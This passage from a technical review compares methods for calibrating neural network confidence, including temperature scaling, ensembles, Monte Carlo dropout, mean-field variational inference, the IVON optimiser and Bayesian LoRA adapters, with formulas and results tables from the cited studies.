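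Hekler and colleagues found that corrections fitted on clean images, such as a temperature, sometimes left a network less well calibrated on severely damaged images than no correction at all, most clearly for EVA. EVA was underconfident on clean images, so a likely explanation is that the correction raised its confidence and the damage then lowered its accuracy.

The direct remedy is to refit T on labelled examples from the new source. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes this approach for classifiers of social media posts, using 625 examples for Reddit and 286 for Twitter. Retraining on examples from the new platform did far more than refitting T to restore the classifiers' ability to tell the categories apart, as expected, since changing T doesn't change which category a classifier predicts.

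*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling only partly corrected a DPO-trained Mistral-7B model's overconfidence on out-of-distribution data. The model's high-confidence answers were still correct less often than their confidence scores indicated.

The sign that a correction has failed is a gap between confidence and accuracy on a fresh labelled sample from current use. Without labels, the failure is easy to miss. As the cloud thickened in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, setting aside the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy on the rest less and less, because many of the wrong predictions were confident.

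Conformal prediction also uses held-out examples, but it returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, provided new data resemble the held-out data.

### A temperature for each input

A network can also learn to choose a temperature for each input. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Attention*, add this to vision Transformers. These networks usually carry an extra "class token", whose final vector z summarises the image and goes to the classifier. A small two-layer network reads the same vector and computes

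T(z) = softplus(w₂ · GELU(W₁z) + b₂) + 0.000001

GELU is a function applied to each entry, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. The matrix W₁, the vector w₂ and the number b₂ are learned, and their starting values make T equal to 1 for every image. The model then divides the classifier's logits by T(z). Training adjusts the whole Transformer along with the temperature network, and the loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the Brier score.

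The table shows ECE on CIFAR-100 for three Transformers, all trained with this combined loss.

| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Per-input temperature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| DeiT | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| Swin | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Per-input temperatures helped all three, but for ViT a single temperature fitted afterwards worked better on its own. A held-out fit is still useful, perhaps because cross-entropy lowers T on examples the network already classifies correctly, for the same reason that it enlarges logits. Liang and colleagues saw one network's average temperature change from reducing confidence to increasing it late in training.

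Other training losses gave less consistent results. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one of them gave ViT an ECE of 0.025 without per-input temperatures and 0.136 with them. The networks were also weak classifiers. With ordinary training, ViT was right on only 66% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding the temperature network raised this to 73%, so some of the gain in calibration may come from better classification. One of the paper's tables also shows accuracy rising by a percentage point after ordinary temperature scaling, which can't change a fixed network's accuracy, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

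Per-input temperatures can in principle respond to unfamiliar images, but the evidence that they do is modest. For ViT with ordinary training, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from damaged copies rose from 0.53 to 0.62. With one loss function, Swin's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

The method needs no labels beyond those in the training set, and it made the saved networks only 0.1% to 0.2% larger. But it has to be part of training, so someone who can only query a finished model can't use it. If the temperature T is nearly the same for every input, the extra network does no more than a single temperature would.

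### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, just as a Bayesian model averages over draws from the posterior. The networks usually agree on inputs similar to the training data, but their different starting points can lead them to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the average less confident. For example, if five networks must choose between "cat" and "dog", and three give "cat" a probability of 0.9 while two give it 0.1, the average for "cat" is 0.58.

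In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ensembles of ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. They also doubled the number of filters in a single network to check whether the gain came just from having more parameters. This did not improve the network's accuracy or calibration on moderately or heavily damaged images, which suggests that the averaging itself matters.

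An ensemble of M models needs no extra labels, but it takes M times as much storage and M times as much compute for training and prediction. This is rarely practical for a large language model. A lighter version trains several final layers on one shared, frozen network, but these layers all receive the same vectors, so their predictions can differ much less. Lehmann and colleagues tried this with five linear classifiers per encoder. For Prithvi, an encoder for satellite images, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

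An ensemble has failed if its members disagree no more on the examples they get wrong than on those they get right. In that case, dividing one model's logits by a single temperature would improve calibration about as much and take far less compute.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at prediction time. The network processes the same input several times, with a new random set of values zeroed each time, and the user averages the resulting probabilities.

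Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this procedure can be read as variational inference. Setting one input of a layer to zero has the same effect as deleting the corresponding row of its weight matrix, so each random pattern of deletions amounts to a draw of the parameters. The approximate posterior for a row w with learned values m is

q(w) = p · N(0, σ²I) + (1 − p) · N(m, σ²I)

where N denotes a Gaussian and σ is small. With probability p the row is close to zero, and otherwise it is close to m. With a Gaussian prior, the ELBO's fit term becomes the usual loss with dropout on, and its divergence term becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of m, which is weight decay. Someone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already done the approximate inference, and only prediction needs to change.

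The approximation is crude because the developer chooses p in advance and training adjusts only m. If the draws represented uncertainty from a lack of data, they would agree more closely as the amount of data grew, but they don't necessarily do so.

Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022), in *BayesFormer*, worked out where dropout should go in a Transformer if every deletion is to correspond to a row of a weight matrix. Their design differs from standard practice in several places:

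- It drops parts of the token and position inputs separately, before the network computes their vectors.
- Each attention head gets three independent deletion patterns, one each for the inputs to its query, key and value matrices.
- It removes the usual dropout on the attention weights, whereas some other methods confine dropout to attention.
- It adds dropout to the input of the feed-forward network.

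The BayesFormer paper compares the standard Transformer design with its own by pretraining the language model RoBERTa with each and fine-tuning it on eight language tasks. BayesFormer raised the average score only from 84.6 to 85.0. On one small task, the standard model's held-out NLL began to rise in the third pass over the data, while BayesFormer's kept falling through all ten passes.

A more direct test was to use the uncertainty estimates to choose which sentences to label for further training. With 11 passes per sentence and a small labelling budget, BayesFormer scored over 4 points higher than standard dropout on a 100-point scale. Sankararaman and colleagues did not report ECE, so the experiments support using BayesFormer to reduce overfitting and choose useful examples, but they do not test its calibration. BayesFormer also required pretraining the model again, which removes the main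 practical advantage of Monte Carlo dropout.

If a network was already trained with dropout, Monte Carlo dropout adds only prediction time, which grows with the number of passes. The method has failed if the passes agree as much on wrong answers as on right ones, or if the averaged prediction is clearly less accurate than a single pass with dropout off.

### Results on damaged images

Ovadia and colleagues compared the methods on images with 16 kinds of damage at five severity levels. They fitted the temperature on undamaged images and used 128 passes for dropout. The table gives medians over the damaged test sets. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all classes, so it can reach 2.

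| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Dropout more than halved ECE on ImageNet but worsened the Brier score, so its probabilities were less useful overall. Only the ensemble improved both substantially. The ensemble's advantage did not fully carry over to predicting ad clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some input categories with random ones. The median ECE there was 0.097 uncorrected, 0.113 with temperature scaling, 0.100 with the ensemble and 0.085 with dropout.

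These were convolutional networks and, for the advertisements, a small feed-forward network, so the ranking may differ for Transformers. The costs carry over more readily:

| Method | Extra labelled data | Training | Prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Hundreds to thousands of examples | One network, plus a brief search | One pass | Unchanged |
| Per-input temperature | None | One network, with the temperature network included | One pass | 0.1% to 0.2% more |
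| Ensemble of M networks | None | M networks | M passes | M times as much |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | One network, with dropout | One pass per draw | Unchanged |

A fair test of a Bayesian method compares it with a single temperature-scaled network and with an ensemble that uses the same number of passes. This also applies to Bayesian methods used on fine-tuning adapters.

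## Distributions over all the network's parameters

Early attempts to train Transformers with a distribution over every parameter mostly made them less accurate, and one of these models could no longer recognise handwritten digits. But language models of up to 773 million parameters, trained in 2024 with a new optimiser and the same kind of distribution, predicted text slightly better than ordinarily trained models. The early failures may therefore have come from the optimiser or the prior rather than from using a distribution over every parameter.

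### One training step

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard method, Bayes by Backprop. It applies mean-field variational inference to the whole network, learning a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every parameter. Each training step draws a separate number ε from a standard Gaussian for each parameter and sets the parameter to w = μ + σε. With a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a draw of −1.2, the parameter is 0.24 for that step. Because this formula gives the effect of μ and σ on w, and therefore on the loss, both can be adjusted by gradient descent on the negative ELBO.

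If the prior for each parameter is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the divergence is a sum over parameters:

KL = Σᵢ ½ [(μᵢ² + σᵢ²)/s² − log(σᵢ²/s²) − 1]

Let N be the number of training examples and g the gradient of the average NLL with respect to one drawn parameter. The gradients for its mean and standard deviation are

for μ: N·g + μ/s²

for σ: N·g·ε + σ/s² − 1/σ

The first is ordinary training with weight decay. In the second, the term −1/σ widens the distribution, while N·g·ε narrows it if noise in this parameter raises the loss. On average the terms balance at

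σ² = 1 / (N·h + 1/s²)

where h is the curvature of the average NLL, which measures how steeply the slope changes as the parameter moves. With 50,000 examples and s = 1, a curvature of 0.01 gives a σ of 0.045. A parameter that makes no difference to the loss has a curvature of 0, and its σ returns to 1, the width of the prior.

At prediction time, running the network once with every parameter at its mean takes less compute than averaging the predictions from several draws of the parameters, but it doesn't account for how much those predictions differ.

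*The Bayesian Transformer*, a master's thesis (Cinquin, 2021), uses a softplus function to keep σ positive. Starting σ at about 0.0009 made training much more stable. Sampling a layer's outputs directly, instead of its parameters, gives less noisy gradients.

### Why parameters fall back to the prior

The fit term of the ELBO grows with the number of examples, and the divergence term grows with the number of parameters, so in a large network the divergence can easily exceed the fit term.

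Suppose a classifier has 10 million parameters and trains on 50,000 images in ten classes, and that networks drawn from the prior give every class about the same probability. Their NLL is log 10, or 2.3, per image, so training can lower the total NLL by at most 115,000. But narrowing one parameter's distribution to a tenth of the prior's width adds 1.8 to the divergence, so narrowing all of them that much adds 18 million. The ELBO would then be far worse than if the network had learned nothing. If the total divergence were limited to 115,000 and split equally among the parameters, no parameter's distribution could be narrower than about 0.89 of its prior width.

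The best solution usually uses a few parameters and leaves the rest unused. For a hidden unit with 100 incoming parameters and one outgoing one, narrowing the distributions over all the incoming parameters to a tenth of the prior's width adds 181 to the penalty for departing from the prior. Fixing the outgoing parameter close to zero adds only about 6, and the incoming parameters can then return to the prior without penalty, because their noise no longer reaches the output. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) describe this as over-pruning in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, and note that it gets worse as networks gain more parameters than they need. The network then underfits, meaning it fits even its training data poorly.

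A common remedy is to multiply the divergence by a number below 1. A factor of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times, so the parameter with σ = 0.045 would instead have σ = 0.014. Coker and colleagues cite experiments in which this improved performance, and suggest that it may compensate for an excessive penalty. However, the result then approximates the posterior for a dataset ten times as large as the one collected, so it may be too confident.

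### What is proved about mean-field networks

Coker and colleagues proved an extreme form of underfitting in fully connected networks with an odd activation function such as tanh (φ(−a) = −φ(a)), fitted to numerical data with Gaussian noise. As the layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation approach those of the prior, regardless of the data. The predictions of the exact posterior for the same networks still depend on the data.

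With one hidden layer of M units, the argument is short. Since the mean-field assumption makes the layers independent, the network's average output is the product of the average outgoing parameters and the average activations, divided by √M. An odd activation averages zero unless the incoming parameters have nonzero means. Both layers therefore need nonzero means to produce anything but zero, and these means add to the divergence. For an input x with D entries, this gives

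|average output| ≤ (2/√M) · (1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL

The best approximation has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its divergence from the prior can't exceed its gain in fit over the prior. That gain has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the width, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as M grows.

In an experiment with two data points, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units was within roughly 0.01 of zero. But the proven bounds are too loose to be informative about networks of ordinary width with realistic amounts of data. The theorem also doesn't cover Transformers, because their usual activations, GELU and ReLU, are not odd functions. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that even extremely wide mean-field networks with such activations can learn. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse, though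 not always because they were approaching the prior.

The mean-field assumption can also produce too little uncertainty. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Burt and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two separate clusters of data. A good model should be less certain in the gap between the clusters. They proved that under the mean-field assumption, on certain lines through the input space, the variance at a point in the gap can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it is at most 0.02 between them. Near-exact sampling from the posterior gave much more uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation was at fault, not the model. The effects of correlated parameters can cancel near the data and add up elsewhere, but the mean-field assumption rules out correlations.

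Depth removes this restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues showed that with two hidden layers, some mean-field distribution can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as one likes. But training may not find that distribution, and in their tests deeper networks were often still too certain in the gap. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a better result with three hidden layers, where a mean-field network became clearly less certain in the gap, although the effect was smaller than with near-exact sampling.

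### Small Transformers on easy tasks

Cinquin and colleagues tested mean-field training on tiny but complete Transformers, using four tasks. For classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, they trained a vision Transformer with two attention blocks on 48,000 images. For labelling the part of speech of each word in English sentences, they trained a model with one attention block on about 205,000 tokens. In the other two tasks, the model predicted the next value in a synthetic number sequence.

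They compared variational inference with ordinary training, an ensemble of 30 networks, dropout with learned rates, and the Laplace approximation, which trains a network normally and then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply. For the two classification tasks, they averaged the outputs from ten draws for each prediction.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST NLL | MNIST ECE | Part-of-speech accuracy | Part-of-speech ECE |
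|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | 0.074 | 0.022 | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 98.3% | 0.113 | 0.033 | 97.1% | 0.026 |
| Dropout with learned rates | 98.1% | 0.064 | 0.020 | 96.4% | 0.031 |
| Laplace approximation | 97.2% | 0.088 | 0.035 | 95.9% | 0.048 |
| Gaussian variational, all parameters | 10.1% | 3.18 | 0.097 | 87.1% | 0.052 |
| Gaussian variational, first attention layer only | 95.9% | 0.135 | 0.041 | 95.9% | 0.034 |

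With a distribution over all its parameters, the digit classifier was right about as often as random guessing. Its NLL was worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving every digit a probability of 10%. On the harder of the two synthetic tasks, the mean squared error rose from 1.17 to 2.95. The Laplace approximation hurt performance much less, probably because the network is still fitted by ordinary training.

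Other shapes for the approximate posterior didn't help. Cinquin and colleagues tried logistic, Cauchy, Student and Laplace distributions, still with independent parameters, and accuracy on MNIST stayed between 9.9% and 10.2%. (A Laplace distribution is a different thing from the Laplace approximation in the table.)

They then looked for a better prior by examining the parameters of 900 Transformers trained in the ordinary way. In most layers, the distribution of parameter values had a single peak. A Gaussian fitted the parameters well in networks trained on digits and parts of speech, but networks trained on the synthetic sequences required a distribution with heavier tails. Correlations between parameters were weak. No single prior suited every task, so they chose one for each.

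The new priors improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case. The gain was at most about 4% on the synthetic tasks and 2% on parts of speech, but it reached 27% on MNIST with a Gaussian posterior and 33% with a Laplace one. If these percentages are relative changes, both MNIST gains bring the negative log-likelihood down only to about 2.32, almost exactly the score for giving every digit the same probability. The new priors stopped the network from making confident random guesses, but apparently did not help it recognise digits.

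Samples from the priors support this reading. Before any training, networks drawn from the standard priors were sometimes quite confident about a digit, while those drawn from the improved priors were almost always close to maximally uncertain, which is sensible for an untrained classifier.

A Bayesian method also couldn't have improved calibration much on these tasks. The ordinarily trained model already had an ECE of 0.022 on MNIST, and the ensemble's was higher. The experiments are good evidence that mean-field training can ruin a Transformer, but we can't infer much from them about how much a working version could help an overconfident one.

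### Transformers with some Bayesian layers

Two earlier projects limited the distribution to part of the network. *Bayesian Layers* (2018), by Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues, describes a software library and uses it on a translation Transformer with 2.8 billion parameters. Putting distributions over the attention and feed-forward matrices raised the parameter count to more than 5 billion, and the model was spread over as many as 512 processor cores. The paper reports state-of-the-art perplexity and more varied predictions. (Perplexity is e raised to the average NLL per token, so lower is better.) A separate language model matched the best perplexity on its benchmark, 23.1. These results show that the computation is feasible at large scale, but the paper gives no calibration figures.

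*Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2021) varied how many of a language model's six blocks had a Bayesian feed-forward network. Each one adds about 4.2 million random parameters.

| Bayesian feed-forward networks | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 41.50 |
| Block 1 | 40.65 |
| Blocks 1 to 2 | 41.11 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 42.45 |
| Blocks 1 to 4 | 47.54 |
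| Blocks 1 to 5 | 54.19 |
| All six | 74.50 |

Making one block Bayesian slightly reduced the model's speech recognition errors, but each further Bayesian block made the perplexity worse. Xue and colleagues suggest that the data leave more uncertainty about the lowest block than about the higher ones. But performance would also decline steadily if the divergence outweighed the fit to the data during training. Cinquin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they extended the Bayesian treatment from one attention layer to the whole network.

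Xue and colleagues centred their prior on the parameters of an already trained Transformer. Cinquin and colleagues object that this is not strictly Bayesian, since the prior should not depend on the training data. Their own improved priors come from networks trained on the same tasks, so they also break this rule, though less severely. Xue and colleagues made predictions using only the mean of each parameter's distribution, so their gains came from training with noise, not from averaging predictions over draws of the parameters.

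### The IVON optimiser

Most Transformers are trained with Adam, usually in a version with weight decay called AdamW. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that a parameter with large gradients doesn't take excessively large steps. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which keeps an average of the curvature h instead of the squared gradients. The width σ of a mean-field posterior also depends on h, so one stored number per parameter determines both the step size and σ.

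At each step IVON draws w = μ + σε, computes the gradient g there and makes these updates:

ĥ = g · (w − μ) / σ²

h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + correction

μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ) / (h + δ)

σ ← 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here ḡ is the running average of the gradient, α is the step size, δ is the weight decay, and λ is usually the number of training examples. When δ = 1/(N·s²), the last line is the balance formula for σ given earlier.

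The first line estimates curvature from a single gradient. If the loss has curvature a, moving from μ to w changes the gradient by a·(w − μ). Multiplying this change by (w − μ)/σ² and averaging over many draws of w gives a, since (w − μ)² averages σ². A single estimate is extremely noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages over a very large number of steps, with β₂ typically around 0.99999, and the correction keeps h positive.

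IVON needs little more computation than Adam because, like Adam, it uses one gradient per step and two running averages per parameter. An earlier optimiser of this type squared the gradient of every example separately, which nearly doubled the training time. Training GPT-2 with 125 million parameters took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW, and the 355-million-parameter version took 44.7 and 37.5 hours. Shen and colleagues attribute this increase of about 20% partly to unoptimised code. These figures don't include the time needed to average several draws at prediction time.

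### Language models and images

Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens of web text.

| Parameters | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The improvement is small, about 0.03 in NLL per token for the largest model. Averaging more than eight draws lowered perplexity further. The comparison may slightly favour IVON, because its settings were tuned on a smaller model while AdamW's came from earlier work. Still, a mean-field posterior over every parameter of a Transformer did not worsen perplexity here, a very different outcome from the MNIST results. The GPT-2 experiments measured only perplexity, so they don't show whether the models were better calibrated.

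The calibration results come from convolutional image classifiers. The next table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent, which often works better than AdamW for these networks.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
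| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the gain in calibration came from averaging predictions over draws of the parameters. With the parameters set to their means, the network was less well calibrated than after SGD. Averaging over 64 draws cut the ECE by a factor of seven. It also lowered the NLL from 1.284 to 0.912, so averaging did more than pull all confidences towards the overall accuracy. But for a small ResNet-20 on Tiny-ImageNet, averaging raised the ECE from 0.020 to 0.060.

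*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) returned to GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and added a correction to IVON that makes the gradients less noisy. Perplexity improved, but tripling the batch size, which takes the same amount of computation, improved it at least as much. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) applied IVON to Transformers that answer questions about images. Training took 0.8% longer than with AdamW for ViLT and 4.2% longer for the larger BEiT-3, which also needed moderately more memory.

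*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) instead uses the random draws to make a language model try more varied solutions during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A smaller λ makes σ larger and the solutions more diverse. Adjusting λ to control diversity means that σ no longer reflects only how uncertain the parameters are given the data.

### Optimiser, prior or idea

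Shen and colleagues also compared IVON with Bayes by Backprop by training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with each method. Both methods started from the same distribution and kept the divergence at full weight.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
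| Ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

Depending on the optimiser, the distribution either improved on SGD or fell slightly short of it. IVON's advantage over the simpler methods was smaller. Dropout had the same ECE, and the ensemble had better accuracy and NLL with five passes per prediction instead of 64, though it required five training runs. The table doesn't include a temperature-scaled network, the competitor that would have needed the least computation.

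An unsuitable starting width can also make training fail. When Shen and colleagues started the same network with h at 0.5, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.006, it reached 92.7% accuracy. When they started with h at 0.001, a σ of about 0.13, it reached only 9.9% accuracy and an NLL of 2.30, the score for uniform guessing. Too large a starting σ can't explain the similar failure on MNIST, because Cinquin started with a much smaller one.

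The number of parameters doesn't obviously explain the failure on MNIST either. With token vectors of length 32 and feed-forward layers of the usual proportions, that Transformer would have fewer than 30,000 parameters. Fitting its 48,000 images perfectly would improve the log-likelihood by about 110,000 over uniform guessing, or roughly 4 per parameter. Ignoring the ELBO's penalty for moving the means, that gain would offset the penalty for narrowing every parameter's distribution to about a hundredth of its prior width. So a solution that recognised digits and had a better ELBO than guessing probably existed, and training failed to find it.

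The prior seems to matter less than the optimiser. IVON succeeded with a plain Gaussian prior centred on zero, while the digit classifier of Cinquin and colleagues guessed almost uniformly despite its specially chosen priors. A bad prior can still do harm, as Cinquin and colleagues showed with networks that were overconfident before any training.

IVON's success is compatible with the argument that the mean-field ELBO favours underfitting, because IVON may do well partly by stopping before it reaches the optimum. In the CIFAR-10 runs, a parameter with no effect on the loss should end up with the prior's σ, which is 0.32 under the published settings. But the running average h changes so slowly that about 13% of its starting value remains after the 200,000 training steps, and the parameter's σ would then be only about 0.017. The starting value and the slow average would therefore keep out most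 of the noise that the ELBO would eventually add. If so, the values of σ partly reflect the optimiser's settings, and users should check them on held-out data like any other tuned quantity.

Training with IVON can also be unstable. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested IVON on a network of 83 parameters. Training diverged from 14 of 20 random starting points, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. In one run that converged, IVON's NLL away from the training data was −0.40, better than the rival's 0.54. (The NLL of a continuous quantity can be negative.) A tiny network with 200 data points is far from IVON's intended use, but the result shows that success on large networks does not guarantee success on small ones. Training the small Transformers of Cinquin and colleagues with IVON, under their original priors, would separate the effect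 of the optimiser from that of the architecture.

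## Distributions over fine-tuning adapters

Developers usually adapt a large language model to a task by freezing its parameters and training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on labelled examples. A posterior over the adapter alone covers millions of parameters instead of billions.

The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with

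W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is an n × d matrix, then B is n × r and A is r × d. The rank r is small, often 8. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the adapted model is at first identical to the frozen one.

A query matrix in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the adapter matrices A and B have 32,768 entries each, together 0.4% of that number. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) put adapters on this model's query matrices, value matrices and output layer, and counted about 6 million adapter parameters.

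Even 6 million parameters are too many for a Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix, which would have 36 trillion entries. Every method therefore simplifies further, either by ignoring most correlations or by treating fewer quantities as random.

Yang and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, fine-tuning data are scarce, and fine-tuning takes so little computation that adding some more is practical.

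### Uncertainty in the frozen model

A posterior over A and B treats W₀ as fixed, so every sampled adapter inherits any errors and overconfidence that earlier training left in W₀.

The low rank also limits which inputs can get different outputs from different draws. For an input vector x, the adapter changes the layer's output by BAx. Some designs keep A and B fixed and randomly rescale or switch off the adapter's r components. In those designs, every draw gives the same output when Ax = 0, so the layer adds no uncertainty, however unfamiliar the input is.

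Bayesian adapters still leave a large gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tested it on undergraduate chemistry and physics. With ordinary LoRA the model was right 53% of the time, and its ECE was 0.23 in both subjects. Three kinds of Bayesian adapter lowered the ECE to between 0.12 and 0.17. Each subject had only about 100 questions, and the test doesn't show how much of the remaining calibration error comes from the frozen weights.

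### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, leaves ordinary fine-tuning unchanged and then applies the Laplace approximation from the previous section to the trained adapter. The Gaussian it fits has covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the predictions on the training examples respond to changes in the parameters, and λ is one divided by the prior's variance. The posterior variance stays close to the prior's in directions that the training data barely constrain.

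To make F small enough to store, Laplace-LoRA treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of F by a product of two smaller matrices. For an attention layer, one of these factors would still be as large as the frozen matrix, with 4,096 rows and columns, so the method keeps only a low-rank version of that factor.

For prediction, Laplace-LoRA treats the logits as a linear function of the adapter parameters. The logits for a given input then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance JΣJᵀ, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the adapter parameters and Σ is the posterior covariance of those parameters. The method samples logits from this distribution and averages their softmax outputs. Suppose the mean logits of two answers differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95 without averaging. If the standard deviation of the difference is 2, averaging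 lowers the confidence to about 0.87, but if it is 0.5, the confidence stays near 0.95. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly for inputs whose logits depend on poorly constrained parameters.

Laplace-LoRA chooses λ by maximising an estimate of the evidence p(D) on the training set, so it needs no held-out data. But computing J requires gradients for every new input. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that prediction with Laplace-LoRA took about 4.4 times as much computation as with ordinary LoRA.

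Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) also starts from a finished adapter but uses no gradients. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to A and use a binary search of at most five rounds to find the largest amount that leaves performance nearly unchanged on 500 training examples. In their main tests, they let the NLL change by at most 0.3% of its original value. They also tried limiting the change in accuracy to 1%.

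A single number σ sets the noise for the whole model. Because B amplifies some directions more than others, TFB rewrites B as U·diag(d)·Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate vectors and d lists the amplification factors. It then rotates A to match and adds noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to each entry in row i. Multiplying by dᵢ cancels the division, so the noise reaches W with the same strength σ in each of the r directions.

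Shi and colleagues proved that, if the NLL curves upwards as noise increases, the search has the same solution as a form of variational inference that weights the divergence from the prior by a chosen factor. Each weighting then corresponds to some tolerance, but the proof does not establish which tolerance corresponds to the actual posterior, so 0.3% remains a practical choice.

With the same batch size as training, the search took 0.2 to 3.6 times as long as training the adapter, and the ratio was highest on the smallest dataset. The search adds to the training time unless the adapter already exists.

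### Learning the noise during fine-tuning

BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns the noise together with the adapter. It applies Bayes by Backprop, the mean-field method from the previous section, to A alone:

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω∘E)

M holds the mean of each entry of A, Ω holds the standard deviation of each entry, E is newly sampled Gaussian noise, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In the layer counted above, Ω adds 32,768 numbers to LoRA's 65,536.

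Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *BLoB* why B has no noise. B starts at zero so that training begins from the frozen model. If B started as noise around zero instead, BA would be a product of two random matrices. Its average would still be zero, but individual draws would vary so much that training would need an impractical number of them. Without noise in B, the noise in A has no effect at first and enters gradually as B grows.

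BLoB treats the entries of A as independent but still allows some correlations between the entries of W, because a random change in one entry of A is multiplied by B and shifts a whole column of W. A mean-field posterior over W would rule out these correlations.

The standard deviations start near zero and must grow quickly during a short fine-tuning run, so BLoB sets each one to G² and trains G. The divergence term then pushes G upwards with a gradient of about −2/G, which is −40 at G = 0.05, compared with about −1 for the usual softplus function. Such details seem to affect accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on a small two-option dataset, plain Bayes by Backprop on a LoRA adapter answered 56.5% of questions correctly, while BLoB answered 69.1% and ordinary LoRA 68.0%.

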